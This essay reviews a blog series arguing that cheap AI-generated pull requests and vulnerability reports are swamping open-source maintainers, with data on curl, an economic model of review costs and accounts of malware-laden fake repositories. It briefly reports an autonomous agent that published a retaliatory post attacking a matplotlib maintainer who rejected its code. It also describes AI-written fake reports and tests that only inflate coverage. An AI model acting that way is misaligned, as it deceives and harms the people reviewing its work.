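# The "OpenSourceShit" essays and the evidence that AI-generated contributions are overwhelming open-source maintainers

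## How work reaches an open-source maintainer

Open-source software is software whose source code, the text that programmers write, anyone may read, change and pass on. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), the usual reference for the term, sets ten conditions on a program's licence. For example, the licence must let anyone redistribute the software without paying a royalty, and let anyone modify it and distribute the result on the same terms. None of the ten conditions requires a project to accept changes from outsiders.

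Many projects have nonetheless grown through contributions from strangers. By May 2026, 1,465 people had contributed changes to the code of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs in phones, cars and televisions, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. By early July 2026, a developer writing as Seuros had published "OpenSourceShit", a series of four essays about whether AI is wrecking this arrangement. Seuros argues that plausible contributions now take almost no effort to produce with AI, while the capacity to review them has not grown, so maintainers are shutting outsiders out.

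A maintainer decides what goes into a project and keeps it working. In a guide for the teaching site freeCodeCamp, BekahHW lists the duties as reviewing and merging code, managing bug reports and feature requests, writing documentation, and dealing with the community. Many maintainers do this unpaid and often alone. Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* that Stenberg told FOSDEM, a developers' conference, that the median project has one maintainer. A project's review capacity is the number of hours its maintainers can spend judging what others submit.

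### A code change, from proposal to merge

Outside work often starts with an issue, a public entry in which somebody reports an error or suggests a feature. Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?* advises newcomers to ask in an issue before doing anything substantial, and to go straight to code only for small fixes or work the project has already discussed. The code arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer either accepts (merges) or closes. On GitHub, a site where projects keep their code, an outsider first makes a copy of the project, called a fork, edits it, and then asks the project to pull in the edits. Nobody needs the project's permission to edit their own fork. GitHub's *Pull requests* says open-source projects like this model because it lets people work without coordinating beforehand. It also means that maintainers can receive a finished proposal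 from a stranger without warning.

A proposed change usually goes through automatic tests before anyone reads it. These tests, called continuous integration (CI), run on every proposed change, and their results appear in the pull request. GitHub's *Continuous integration* lists style checks, security checks and functional tests among them. A maintainer then reads the diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes, and approves the change, asks for revisions or declines it. Projects can set requirements for merging, and GitHub disables the merge button until a pull request meets them. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists an approving review and passing CI checks as common requirements. Open Source Guides tells contributors that they may also get no response.

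Passing CI shows only that the change broke nothing the tests cover. Maintainers still have to judge whether the project wants the change, and that may be most of the work. *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026) gives an example. Steve Ruiz, who now runs the drawing-software company tldraw, once wanted more kinds of arrowhead in Excalidraw, an open-source drawing tool, so he wrote the code and opened a pull request. The next day the maintainers closed it, pointing to their rule that contributors open an issue first. The discussion that followed was mostly about design, including how a user picks the arrowhead at each end, which parts of the interface to adapt, and whether the program needed new icons. After a few rounds, Ruiz wrote a second pull request and Excalidraw merged it. Ruiz thinks that with today's AI tools, the discussion would still have been necessary, but the final coding would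 have been almost a formality.

### A vulnerability report, from private message to public entry

A security flaw should be reported privately, because a public notice would alert attackers at the same time as the people who could fix it. The finder therefore sends the project a private message called a vulnerability report. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the stages of this process at curl, and a serious case from 2026 illustrates them.

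On 15 September, Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported a flaw in curl's handling of certain uploads. The program kept using a piece of memory after freeing it, which could in principle let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. Any such report first goes through triage, the sorting of submissions into real, false, duplicate or unimportant. Curl's security team confirmed Tong's report within hours. It rated the flaw HIGH, the second-highest of four severity levels, rather than CRITICAL because an attacker would need several unlikely conditions to hold at once.

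For flaws this serious, curl's disclosure policy keeps the fix in a private branch, a version of the code that only the reporter and the security team can see. Operating-system distributors get at most seven days' notice. The team adds the fix to the public code no more than 48 hours before releasing it. In Tong's case, the team also cut the wait for the release from eight weeks to six.

The release comes with an advisory explaining the flaw and an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which dates from 1999. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes the catalogue as a dictionary that gives each known vulnerability its own identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rules allow authorised bodies, including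 open-source projects, to assign identifiers, and curl assigns its own.

Stenberg points out that each CVE number issued for curl prompts security teams around the world to patch, so curl tries not to issue numbers for flaws that no user will ever meet. Refusing a number also takes up maintainers' time, because reporters can contest the decision. One appealed to MITRE, the corporation that maintains the CVE catalogue, over a bug that curl had fixed in December 2025 and considered too remote to warrant a number. MITRE contacted curl about the case in February 2026, asked for its reasons again in May and June, and then upheld the refusal.

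Most reports end much earlier. In 2025 Stenberg wrote that most identified no security problem, and that some described ordinary bugs, which the team moved to the public tracker. The confirmed rate is the share of reports that turn out to describe a real vulnerability.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked reporters to file anything of LOW or MEDIUM severity as a public issue, and it keeps only more serious flaws private. The team could quickly place more than 90% of recent years' submissions below HIGH, so most reports that used to arrive privately should now be public. Counts of curl's private reports from before and after that date are therefore not comparable.

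### Bug bounties and HackerOne

Some organisations run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting confirmed vulnerabilities. HackerOne's *What Are Bug Bounties and How Do They Work?* explains that the sum varies with severity. Curl's bounty, which ended in January 2026, offered from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. The unpaid counterpart is a vulnerability disclosure programme, which HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP* describes as a structured way for outsiders to report what they find, with guidelines on where to send it.

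HackerOne runs a platform for both kinds of programme. Curl still receives its private reports there but no longer pays for them. Stenberg has listed what a project needs from such a platform, including an account for every reporter, submissions that start private, a place where the team can talk without the reporter seeing, and publication of every report, right or wrong, once the team has dealt with it.

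*How Hai Triage Works* describes triage as a paid extra on HackerOne. An AI system looks at each new report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes, and can close it as spam or a duplicate or route it onward. HackerOne's analysts then validate the remaining reports. A project without this service has to sort its own reports.

Reporters on the platform also have a reputation score. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a reporter gains seven points for a resolved report, loses five for a report with no valid, reproducible problem, and loses ten for spam. This should discourage careless reports, but it can do little to stop someone who is willing to start again under another name. Brockmeier notes that Stenberg had the same problem when he tried banning people who sent in AI-written reports, because a banned user could open a new account the next day.

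### Assistants and agents

A person may use an AI assistant to draft a fix or a report, then read the result, test it and submit it through these channels. Open Source Guides accepts this and holds the contributor responsible for the result. An agent, by contrast, is a program built on a language model that can run commands, edit files and complete a task with little supervision. A pull request written by an AI coding agent such as Codex, Copilot or Devin is called an agentic pull request. Some agents also submit the pull request themselves. daily.dev's *Is AI Overwhelming Open Source?* mentions an autonomous agent that published a retaliatory blog post after matplotlib, a plotting library, rejected its pull request.

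Many contributions fall in between, and a maintainer cannot easily see how much attention a human gave them. Ruiz came to suspect that many pull requests to tldraw came from a single AI prompt to fix a listed issue. The clues were all outside the code: the submitters ignored the project's template, abandoned large changes because they had not signed its contributor agreement, made their commits at oddly short intervals, and had dozens of pull requests across dozens of other projects.

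Some agent-written code comes from a project's own maintainers. Ruiz writes code with AI and expects tldraw's staff to do the same. One of Ruiz's shortcuts has Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turn a hasty note into a full issue, and another has it attempt the fix. A count of agentic pull requests can therefore include both those from maintainers using agents on projects they know and those from outsiders who have never looked at the code. Complaints about a flood of contributions are mostly about pull requests from outsiders.

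### What checking costs in each channel

Pull requests, issues and vulnerability reports are separate channels, and the work a bad submission creates for maintainers differs between them. Poor issues are the easiest to ignore. Ruiz used to file nearly empty ones as reminders, and they did no harm because nobody would have put serious effort into a fix with so little information. With a pull request, CI does some of the checking automatically, and in a public project anyone who knows the code can comment. But maintainers still have to understand the change and, if they merge it, look after it for years.

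A vulnerability report gets little of that help. The team can hardly ignore it, because it may be true, and if it is private, only a few trusted people may read it. Stenberg estimated in July 2025 that each report to curl occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of skilled labour per report, even if the report turns out to be worthless.

People nevertheless use evidence from one channel to make a case about another. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* argues that contributions have become easy to create but no easier to review. Its examples include the end of curl's bounty, which concerned vulnerability reports, and the Ghostty project's decision to accept code by invitation only. The remedies it announces include settings that limit pull requests to a project's collaborators or turn them off. These are contribution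 restrictions, meaning project rules or platform settings that limit who may submit or whether AI may be used. Such settings could help a project in Ghostty's position, but they would not have stopped any of the reports sent to curl on HackerOne. Curl treats the channels separately. Throughout July 2026 it accepted no vulnerability reports but left issues and pull requests open as usual.

Submitters also send reports through the wrong channel. In *Documentation*, a proposed revision of the Linux kernel's guidance, Tarreau (2026) observed that automated tools were increasing the number of security reports, even though most of these reports belonged with the regular bugs. Handling a regular bug as a security report takes more work than necessary.

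### False, unwanted, or too many

Maintainers who say that AI submissions are wearing them out may have quite different troubles in mind.

Some submissions describe bugs that do not exist. In May 2025 curl received a report of a new exploit in its handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol, with a proof of concept and output from a debugging tool. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg spent far too long on the report before finding that the function it blamed did not exist in curl and that the debugging session was fake. Ruiz received pull requests that fixed bugs tldraw did not have, and traced them to issues that Ruiz's own AI shortcut had got wrong. "AI slop" is the common name for AI-generated submissions that look competent but are wrong, invented or useless.

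Other contributions are correct but unwanted. Many of the pull requests that troubled Ruiz were formally sound and passed every check, yet some ignored the patterns of the existing code or duplicated parts of it. Ruiz felt that cleaning these up took more work than producing the change from scratch with an AI tool. People sent unwanted changes long before they had AI tools; Ruiz once sent a text editor's maintainers a complete rewrite in another programming language, for fun. Stenberg describes a similar problem with security reports, in which AI models combine options that no real application would use together, and reporters present the odd result as a vulnerability even though fixing this real behaviour would protect nobody.

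Correct submissions can also be too numerous for maintainers to handle. By May 2026 Stenberg was describing a high volume of high-quality security reports, and by October he said curl's key maintainers were close to the limit of what they could manage. Linux had a related problem with duplicate reports, which someone still has to answer even if they are accurate. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, a news item from May 2026, quotes the kernel's founder calling the security list almost unmanageable because different people kept finding the same bugs with the same tools.

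A remedy for one of these complaints may do nothing for the others. Requiring a working demonstration of the flaw filters out invented vulnerabilities, and requiring a discussion before any code is submitted prevents changes that nobody asked for. Valid, relevant reports pass both tests, and when there are too many of them, only more reviewers, faster reviewing or fewer submissions will help. Better AI models should reduce the number of false reports but may well increase the number of true ones. The share of reports that are confirmed can then recover while maintainers' workload keeps growing.

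## What the four essays argue

Seuros traces three different problems (false reports, unwanted changes and sheer volume) to the same cause, which is that contributions take little effort to produce but maintainers can review only so many. The first of the four essays makes this economic argument. The second describes the people Seuros blames, the third covers criminals who publish malicious copies of projects, and the fourth predicts that projects now closing to outsiders will stay closed.

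### Seuros and the reception of the series

Seuros is Abdelkader Boudih, a developer in Tangier, Morocco, whose GitHub profile features small tools for the programming language Ruby. The two most popular, with 613 and 555 stars (users' public bookmarks), are add-ons for a program that installs web applications on servers. The profile also lists membership of the GitHub organisations behind Ruby on Rails, a widely used web framework, and RSpec, a testing tool. Seuros therefore writes as a working maintainer, but has no stated role at curl, Ghostty or the other large projects the essays use as examples, and relies on other people's reports about them.

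In *The Accidental Maintainer*, part of an earlier series on open source, Seuros argues from experience that "every detailed bug report is actually a job interview." Seuros found that a Ruby package failed on Windows in an unusual case, and wrote a long report with the exact steps to reproduce the fault, details of the computer's setup and a possible fix. Benjamin Fleischer, who maintained the package, responded by making Seuros a maintainer too, with no trial period.

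This story helps to explain the later essays. Fleischer could take a careful report as a sign of a careful person because writing one took effort. A chatbot can now produce the steps, the diagnosis and the proposed fix for somebody who has never used the software. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) writes from a maintainer's side that outsiders now tend to send pull requests where they once sent issues, and that the issues that do arrive often have an AI-generated analysis attached. The analysis may be correct, but the maintainer can no longer infer much about the sender from it.

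Maintainers already had plenty of work before AI, though. In *The Accidental Maintainer*, Seuros recalls a bank that wanted support for a long-outdated version of Ruby, and a user of a brand-new Linux system whose problem turned out to be in Ruby itself. Seuros had to investigate such requests unpaid, and none were written by a language model. Seuros also does not object to AI as such. The blog's *About Me* page lists language models among the tools Seuros uses, and includes a joke about arguing with one over its code.

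The essays are not individually dated. All four were on the blog's list of posts tagged "maintainers" by 3 July 2026, and the third describes events of June 2026, so it must have appeared in June or early July. Their readership is unknown. Archived copies show no comments on any of them, and the series does not seem to have attracted press coverage or a large discussion elsewhere.

Others had already made this argument. Hackaday's *What About The Droid Attack On The Repos?* (2026) discussed it in February, after the developer Jeff Geerling said that AI was destroying open source by flooding projects with worthless agentic pull requests. GitHub's "Eternal September" post made much the same case. The series is useful mainly because it collects the argument, its figures and its predictions in one place.

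### Part 1: cheap to write, slow to check

Seuros begins *OpenSourceShit Part 1* with the end of curl's bounty, then lists other projects with similar complaints, including the game engine Godot and the JavaScript runtime Node.js. Because these projects differ in programming language and governance, Seuros infers that the cause must be something they all share, not how curl handled its reports.

A second list covers projects that, by Seuros's account, restricted AI-written or outside contributions in the first three weeks of January 2026, including Ghostty, tldraw, and the operating system NetBSD. None of them changed its licence. The code stays open, but it is now harder for outsiders to get changes into the original project. Seuros thinks maintainers try this first because closing a project to outside code takes only a sentence in its instructions for contributors, while changing a licence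 takes lawyers and a public argument.

Seuros's explanation is that effort used to filter contributions, though nobody designed it to. Writing a pull request or a vulnerability report took some time and at least a little understanding of the code, so people who did not care enough never submitted one. AI has removed most of the sender's effort but has not reduced the maintainer's, because somebody still has to read the change. Seuros adds that about 60% of maintainers are unpaid, so a project cannot simply demand more hours of review when submissions increase.

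Seuros exaggerates in calling the sender's effort "the only spam filter open source ever had", since there are also CI, HackerOne's reputation scores and rules like Excalidraw's about opening an issue first. But each of these has a weakness that effort did not. An AI agent can run the tests itself and keep trying until they pass, a sender with a poor reputation can open a new account, and somebody usually has to enforce a rule about issues. The effort required of senders filtered contributions before maintainers saw them, with no work on the maintainers' part.

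The essay also relies on the idea that people send contributions because they hope to gain something, though Seuros treats this more lightly. Seuros says that curl, by ending its payments, removed the reason to spend five minutes with a chatbot in the hope of a four-figure reward. But if a submission takes almost no effort, a very small reward is enough, and it need not be money. Hackaday points out that Geerling pays no bounties and has the same problem.

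Neil suspects that many senders want a better-looking CV, since recruiters look at the contributions on people's public GitHub profiles. Somebody can ask Claude to find interesting projects, find faults in them, and write the pull requests, without using or caring about any of the software. Neil admits that this suspicion is partly cynicism and that some of the contributors are probably sincere. AI makes these contributions easy to produce in large numbers, and if Neil is right, the public profile gives people a reason to send them. A project can't remove that reason by ending its own bounty.

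Seuros then cites a dataset of agentic pull requests to argue that maintainers turn down most of them because there are too many to review, and only a minority because the code is bad. This claim is stronger than the rest of Part 1 needs, because bad contributions that take little effort to produce would exhaust maintainers even if they rejected every one on its merits.

### Part 2: eight kinds of people

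*OpenSourceShit Part 2* describes eight types of people who send the submissions and gives them mocking names. Seuros says that all eight types come from personal experience and that most of these people believe they are helping.

| Type | What the person does | What a maintainer has to review |
|---|---|---|
| Ex Stack | Lists famous former employers and a string of start-ups whose products look AI-generated | Nothing described |
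| Qemu Kid | Announces a universal operating system that is really one AI-written file, or an app for a situation they have never been in | Nothing described |
| Duplication Lover | Runs a project and objects when somebody offers to remove its repeated code | Nothing; this person does the reviewing |
| Serial Forker | Releases somebody else's project under a new name, without credit | Nothing |
| Haiku-Powered Imbecile | Strings technical terms together into confident nonsense | Possibly comments |
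| Test Bombardier | Submits a thousand AI-written tests that check almost nothing | Pull requests |
| Security Advisor | Flags thousands of supposedly critical flaws | Pull requests |
| Vendor-Lock Reverter | Copies a project, restores the features its author had removed, then offers the author a job | Nothing |

Of the eight types, only the Test Bombardier and the Security Advisor clearly add to anyone's review queue. The other six may be annoying, and the Serial Forker and the Vendor-Lock Reverter take credit or work from the original author, but closing a project to all outside code would not affect them. Seuros concludes that these eight types, multiplied by a few thousand, are the reason curl and Ghostty closed, but the descriptions of those six do not support this.

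The Duplication Lover reverses the usual roles. Seuros, or someone like Seuros, is the outsider with a sound pull request, and the project's owner rejects it out of pride. Seuros compares this with the 31% of rejections that, according to the dataset in Part 1, were due to workflow rather than faulty code, and remarks that the friction in this case comes from ego, not AI volume. The remark weakens Part 1, which treats the same 31% as a sign that maintainers have too much to review, because maintainers can evidently reject good code for other reasons.

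The Test Bombardier exploits coverage, a common measure of how much of a program's code runs during its tests. This person has a language model write a thousand tests for an existing library, submits them as an improvement in coverage, and announces on social media that they have fixed a bug. The tests run the code but check only that it returns something, so a function that returns the wrong answer still passes. Coverage rises, to 94% in Seuros's example, but the tests don't show whether the program works. CI doesn't catch the problem because tests that can hardly fail will all pass, so a maintainer has to read enough of them to see that they check almost nothing.

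According to Seuros, the Security Advisor opened 2,400 pull requests in one week and marked every one as critical. That is about one every four minutes, day and night, so the sender cannot have examined them carefully. Some concerned problems that the maintainers already knew about and planned to fix in a later release. The rest concerned working code, dating back as far as 1983, that nobody had needed to change. If maintainers needed only ten minutes to dismiss each request, they would have spent 400 hours in total.

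Seuros calls this the same story as curl's, spread across many projects, although curl received its reports privately and these pull requests would normally have been public.

Seuros does not link to any of the people described, explaining that naming an account in front of an audience would set a crowd on it and that anyone who wants proof can look through Seuros's own GitHub history. This is considerate, but it leaves readers with little beyond Seuros's word. Most of the episodes have no date or project name, so even a patient reader might not be able to find the matching entries in that history. If readers trust Seuros, and the public record of maintenance work gives them some reason to, Part 2 establishes that these things have happened at least once, but not how common they are, whether they are becoming more common, or how often AI was involved.

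The figure of 2,400 is especially hard to trace because Seuros does not give its source. Seuros's notifications would show only the pull requests sent to projects that Seuros follows, so the total must come from somewhere else, perhaps the sender's public profile.

Part 2 also covers only bad experiences. Seuros's earlier series included *The Ecosystem of OSS Contributors*, about more than 15 types of contributor who help projects thrive. Neither essay includes counts of contributors, so readers can't tell whether helpful ones have become rarer or just harder to notice.

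Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal library called SwiftTerm, also describes an unflattering type in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), the Promptsplainer, who pastes a maintainer's objections into a chatbot and pastes back the answer. De Icaza does not identify these people either, but does name the project, so readers can look at its pull requests. De Icaza estimates that about 80% of them now involve AI.

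De Icaza also says that AI-written fixes have improved. The early ones, which de Icaza mostly found by looking through other people's forks, treated symptoms and were not worth merging, but over the past year such fixes have become roughly right. Part 2 gives no timeline, so readers cannot tell whether the Test Bombardier belongs to the period of bad fixes or is still active.

### Part 3: malicious copies of projects

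*OpenSourceShit Part 3* is about people who publish copies of open-source projects, or of the projects' websites, to spread malware, much of which steals passwords and other credentials. They contribute nothing to the real projects, but rely on their good names to persuade people to install the malware. Seuros cites about a dozen cases. In three that can be compared with security researchers' findings, the main figures hold up, but some of the details and conclusions do not.

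One campaign used 109 fake repositories (the places on GitHub where projects keep their files). Fielenbach (2026) gives the same number in *Cloned, Loaded, and Stolen*, a report for the security firm Hexastrike. VPNCentral's *109 fake GitHub repositories spread SmartLoader and StealC malware* gives the same count of 103 accounts as Seuros, and explains that the copies kept most of the original code but replaced the real instructions with links to malware.

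Seuros writes that another campaign offered fake installers for the AI assistant OpenClaw in March 2026. Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!* dates the fakes to between 2 and 10 February. The news spread in March, for instance through Malwarebytes' *Beware of fake OpenClaw installers, even if Bing points you to GitHub* (2026). Seuros also writes that the attackers had tuned their page to rank highly in Bing's AI search, but Huntress found that hosting it on GitHub had been enough.

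Seuros is right that a new imitation appeared the day after GitHub removed the first. Seuros concludes that forms and queues slow GitHub's staff while attackers run scripts. In this case, however, GitHub removed the fakes within eight hours of hearing from Huntress, and Huntress does not report that a script created the replacement.

The third case involves hijacked accounts on Google's advertising service. *Hijacked Google Ads Push Fake 7-Zip, Notepad++ and Office Downloads* (Bîzgă, 2026), published by the security company Bitdefender, reports at least 35 hijacked accounts and more than 200 malicious advertisements. Seuros presents this as evidence that small projects have become worth attacking, since one good victim repays the cost of the advertising many times over. But the advertisements imitated Microsoft Office and Apple's Final Cut Pro as well as small free tools, and the criminals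 may not have paid for the advertising, since they used other businesses' accounts.

The problem is large. Seuros mentions a single operation with about 10,000 copied repositories. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used 10,000 Fake GitHub Repositories to Spread Trojan Malware* says GitHub removed many of them after the findings were published, although new copies reportedly remained active later. Hexnode describes separate research by the company Island that found about 7,600 malicious repositories spread over nearly 6,600 disposable accounts.

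AI's part in this is less clear. Seuros concedes that ImageGlass, an image viewer, had the same problem in 2020, when its developer warned users about an exact copy of the project's homepage that delivered malware. *Stargazers Ghost Network* (Terefos, 2024) describes a network of GitHub accounts that spread malicious links and starred one another's repositories to make them look genuine. Seuros argues that copying a site used to take a little skill and that with AI it takes none. Seuros's example is a fake site for Corepack, a JavaScript tool, where the FAQ confused the package manager Yarn with decorating streets with knitting.

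That reply has some independent support. Trend Micro's *AI-Assisted Fake GitHub Repositories Fuel SmartLoader and LummaStealer Distribution* found attackers using AI-generated text to make fake repositories look legitimate. So AI has probably made the trick easier, but criminals were doing it on a large scale without much help from AI.

These copies would be little evidence for the main thesis even if AI had written all of them, because nobody submits them to the real project for review. They mostly harm the users who install them, and GitHub does most of the work of removing them. Maintainers do lose some time, but far less than a queue of pull requests would take. Corepack's maintainers had to answer an issue about the fake site and raise the matter with the foundation behind the project. One of the accounts behind the OpenClaw fakes had also posted a promotional issue on the real project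 twice, and a member closed the second as spam.

Seuros acknowledges that restricting contributions would not help either, because a maintainer can review every pull request by hand and still find that the top search result for the project is a fake. So Part 3 offers an analogy. Attackers can produce copies in bulk while GitHub checks complaints one at a time, much as people can send pull requests in bulk while maintainers read them one at a time. The analogy may be good, but evidence about GitHub's moderation does not show what is happening in maintainers' review queues.

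### Part 4: a closing with nobody to negotiate with

In *OpenSourceShit Part 4*, Seuros compares the restrictions of January 2026 with an older way of closing projects. Between 2018 and 2024, the software companies MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis adopted more restrictive licences, in most cases to stop cloud providers such as Amazon from selling the companies' software as a service without contributing anything back. Seuros argues that each company had an identifiable opponent with lawyers and a reason to settle eventually. Elastic returned to an open-source licence in 2024, after Amazon had committed to its own version of the software, and Redis followed in 2025.

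The new restrictions have no such opponent. A project cannot negotiate with thousands of strangers, with the operators of 109 fake repositories, or with the agent that published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer for rejecting its code. A sender who fails today can try again next month for free. Seuros concludes that there is no dispute to settle that would let Ghostty or curl return to the old arrangement. In this account, open source survives because the code stays readable and mostly keeps its licence, but maintainers stop assuming that strangers mean well.

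The history does not fully support the contrast between identifiable and faceless opponents. Seuros names four companies that changed their licences and reports a return to open source for only two, so having an identifiable opponent does not guarantee a reopening. Several of the faceless opponents come from Part 3, and restricting contributions would not stop them because they were not trying to contribute.

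The step from "nobody to negotiate with" to "never" has a more serious gap. Nobody negotiated with spammers, yet most people still accept e-mail from strangers because filters became good enough. A project might similarly reopen if it had an easy way to sort submissions or a system for vouching for newcomers, or if AI-written code improved enough to make the average submission worth reading again. Seuros's own account of curl supports this possibility, since it treats the bounty as an incentive that the project could remove. Seuros may be right that none of this will be enough, but Part 4 gives no argument for that claim.

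### Five claims that evidence can test

1. The quality of contributions has collapsed. For vulnerability reports, this would mean a fall in the confirmed rate, and for code, a fall in the share of pull requests worth merging. The period matters, because Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in April 2026 that curl had stopped receiving AI slop in its security reports. Seuros does not mention this change.

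2. Cheap production is the cause. A surge in submissions after AI tools became common would fit the claim, but bounties, public profiles and a growing number of programmers could also contribute to one. The claim further assumes that AI has done little to speed up reviewing.

3. The problem is general and not curl's alone. Seuros lists projects that complained, and such a list cannot show what is typical. A survey can do somewhat better: Help Net Security reports one by the Linux Foundation in which 234 contributors and maintainers put the share of low-quality or AI-generated pull requests at about one in four. That figure mixes poor work with AI-written work of any quality.

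4. Most rejections are due to volume. The 31% that Seuros cites would not be a majority even if volume explained all of it. To test the claim, researchers need to know why maintainers closed each pull request, and many maintainers close one without giving a reason.

5. The closing is permanent. A few months of restrictions cannot prove this, but it would count against the claim if any project on Seuros's list let outsiders back in.

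## The cost argument as a model

Seuros's second claim, that contributions overwhelm maintainers because they are so easy to produce, rests on a few sentences of economics in Part 1. Putting numbers on the argument makes it easier to see which quantities matter and which remedies could work. Curl's vulnerability reports are the best case to use because Stenberg has published most of the figures needed.

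### What a real finding costs

Let V be the number of reports a project receives in a year, p the confirmed rate, and h the hours the whole team spends checking one report. The team spends V × h hours a year checking reports and finds V × p real vulnerabilities, which is h / p hours for each one.

Suppose h is 3 hours, for instance three people spending an hour each, which is within Stenberg's estimate. At a confirmed rate of 15%, roughly curl's rate before 2025, the team spends 20 hours checking reports for every real vulnerability it finds, and at 5% it spends 60 hours.

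The cost per finding does not depend on the number of reports, but the total cost does. The table below starts from a hypothetical 100 reports in 2024. Its later volumes are rounded from figures given by Stenberg, who wrote in April 2026 that reports were arriving at "about double" the 2025 rate, which was itself "more than double" that of previous years.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed rate | Hours of checking | Real vulnerabilities | Hours per real vulnerability |
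|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 15% | 300 | 15 | 20 |
| 2025 | 200 | 5% | 600 | 10 | 60 |
| Spring 2026, as a yearly rate | 400 | 15% | 1,200 | 60 | 20 |

By spring 2026 a real vulnerability costs no more to find than in 2024, yet checking takes four times as long.

When a check shows that a report is correct, someone still has to write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared, write the advisory and correspond with the reporter. If this takes f hours per correct report, the total workload is V × (h + p × f). With f at 10 hours, a figure invented for illustration, the three totals are 450, 700 and 1,800 hours. The workload grows by a factor of about 2.6 between 2025 and spring 2026, although the number of reports only doubles, because a larger share of them lead to repairs.

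The confirmed rate also leaves out ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says that a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once in November 2026. Curl confirmed only five (11%) as vulnerabilities, but another 36 were real bugs with no security impact. So p can be low even when many reports are useful and maintainers have plenty to fix.

Reports also differ in how long they take to check. After five and a half years of the bounty, Stenberg wrote that 65% of submissions had been neither vulnerabilities nor bugs, and that this was usually no problem because the team could dismiss the worst ones in minutes. Long, well-argued false reports took much more time. At a confirmed rate of 5%, there are 19 false reports for each real one. Dismissing all 19 takes the team less than two hours at six minutes each, but 57 hours at three hours each. AI may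 therefore have done more harm by making false reports plausible than by making them numerous, which Seuros tends to obscure by emphasizing the sender's effort.

### What the sender stands to gain

A sender has a reason to submit a report when the expected gain exceeds the cost of producing the report. This condition is q × R + b > c, where q is the chance that the project confirms the report, R is the reward, b is any other benefit (such as a better CV or the satisfaction of helping), and c is the cost.

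Stenberg (2026) reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the programme paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of about $1,150 each. At a 5% chance of success, a report was worth about $57 on average to its sender. That comes to under $4 an hour for two days spent reading curl's code, and nearly $700 an hour for Seuros's five minutes with a chatbot.

Senders' chances of earning a bounty differed widely, though. By the time of Stenberg's earlier tally, curl had paid 27 people, and five of them had received about 69% of the money. A researcher who is right half the time can expect $575 per report, enough to justify a good deal of reading. A guesser who is right once in a hundred attempts can expect only $11.50, but that still pays for five minutes' work, and AI made guessing take almost no effort.

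Ending the bounty sets R to zero, which should stop anyone who was only after the money. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg reported that the flood had subsided substantially, but curl had changed its reporting platform at the same time, so the effect of ending the bounty is hard to isolate. By mid-March, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, no security reporter had questioned the missing reward. But by April, reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Better tools can explain that increase, since they lower c and raise q, but the bounty cannot.

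Removing a reward may also drive away skilled people. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) cites earlier research in which higher rewards were associated with more reported vulnerabilities. Curl has not run short of real findings since January, but a less famous project might.

A deposit, refunded if the report proves correct, would work differently because it would mainly penalise being wrong, which is what maintainers want to discourage. If the bounty had continued, a deposit of about $61 would have wiped out the expected gain of somebody with a 5% chance of success, even if the report took no effort. The researcher who is right half the time would still expect to gain about $545.

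Stenberg decided against charging because international payments and refund disputes would create work, and some people with genuine findings would not pay. Economists have found similar difficulties with fees at scientific journals, which also face a surge of AI-assisted submissions. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) compares a fee with a limit on submissions per author. A limit makes authors pick their best work, while a fee that cuts reviewing by the same amount can price some authors out. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) adds that authors send rejected papers to other journals, so a fee reduces reviewing overall only if authors give up, try fewer journals or choose journals that need fewer referee reports. A deposit at curl might likewise send people who submit guesses to another project.

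Banning offenders works like a deposit, except that the sender loses an account instead of money. Newcomers can open another account, so bans mostly deter established researchers, who least need deterring. Stenberg has asked for platforms to offer a minimum account age, which would make a banned account harder to replace without involving payments.

### Effort as a signal

Economists call an action a costly signal if it reveals something hidden because it is easier for some people than for others. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work. Suppose that somebody who knew curl's code once needed five hours to write a plausible report and had a 50% chance of success, while somebody who didn't know it needed forty hours and had a 5% chance. The first person could expect to earn $115 an hour and the second about $1.40. Only the first would bother, so maintainers could infer something about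 the sender just from receiving a report.

If a chatbot does the part that used to require understanding and cuts both times to five minutes, both people submit. The filter then fails, because maintainers can no longer learn anything about the sender from a report's arrival. If AI had only halved both times, the ratio between their hourly pay would have stayed the same, and most guessers would still have stayed away.

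Robles and German (2026) apply this reasoning to open source in *You can contribute if you*, a study of 209 projects' policies on AI. They argue that effort used to indicate that a change was probably worth reading, and that a newcomer might be worth teaching even if the change was poor. AI weakens both signals because it can write the explanation, the tests and the replies to a reviewer as well as the code. The formula h / p does not account for the loss of the second signal, which matters because a maintainer who spends an evening on a weak first patch may be training someone who will later share the reviewing.

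Effort was a crude filter, though. GitHub acknowledges that the old barriers also excluded people, and Robles and German point out that AI can help contributors understand unfamiliar code and express themselves clearly. Some of the new submissions must come from capable people who previously lacked the time or confidence.

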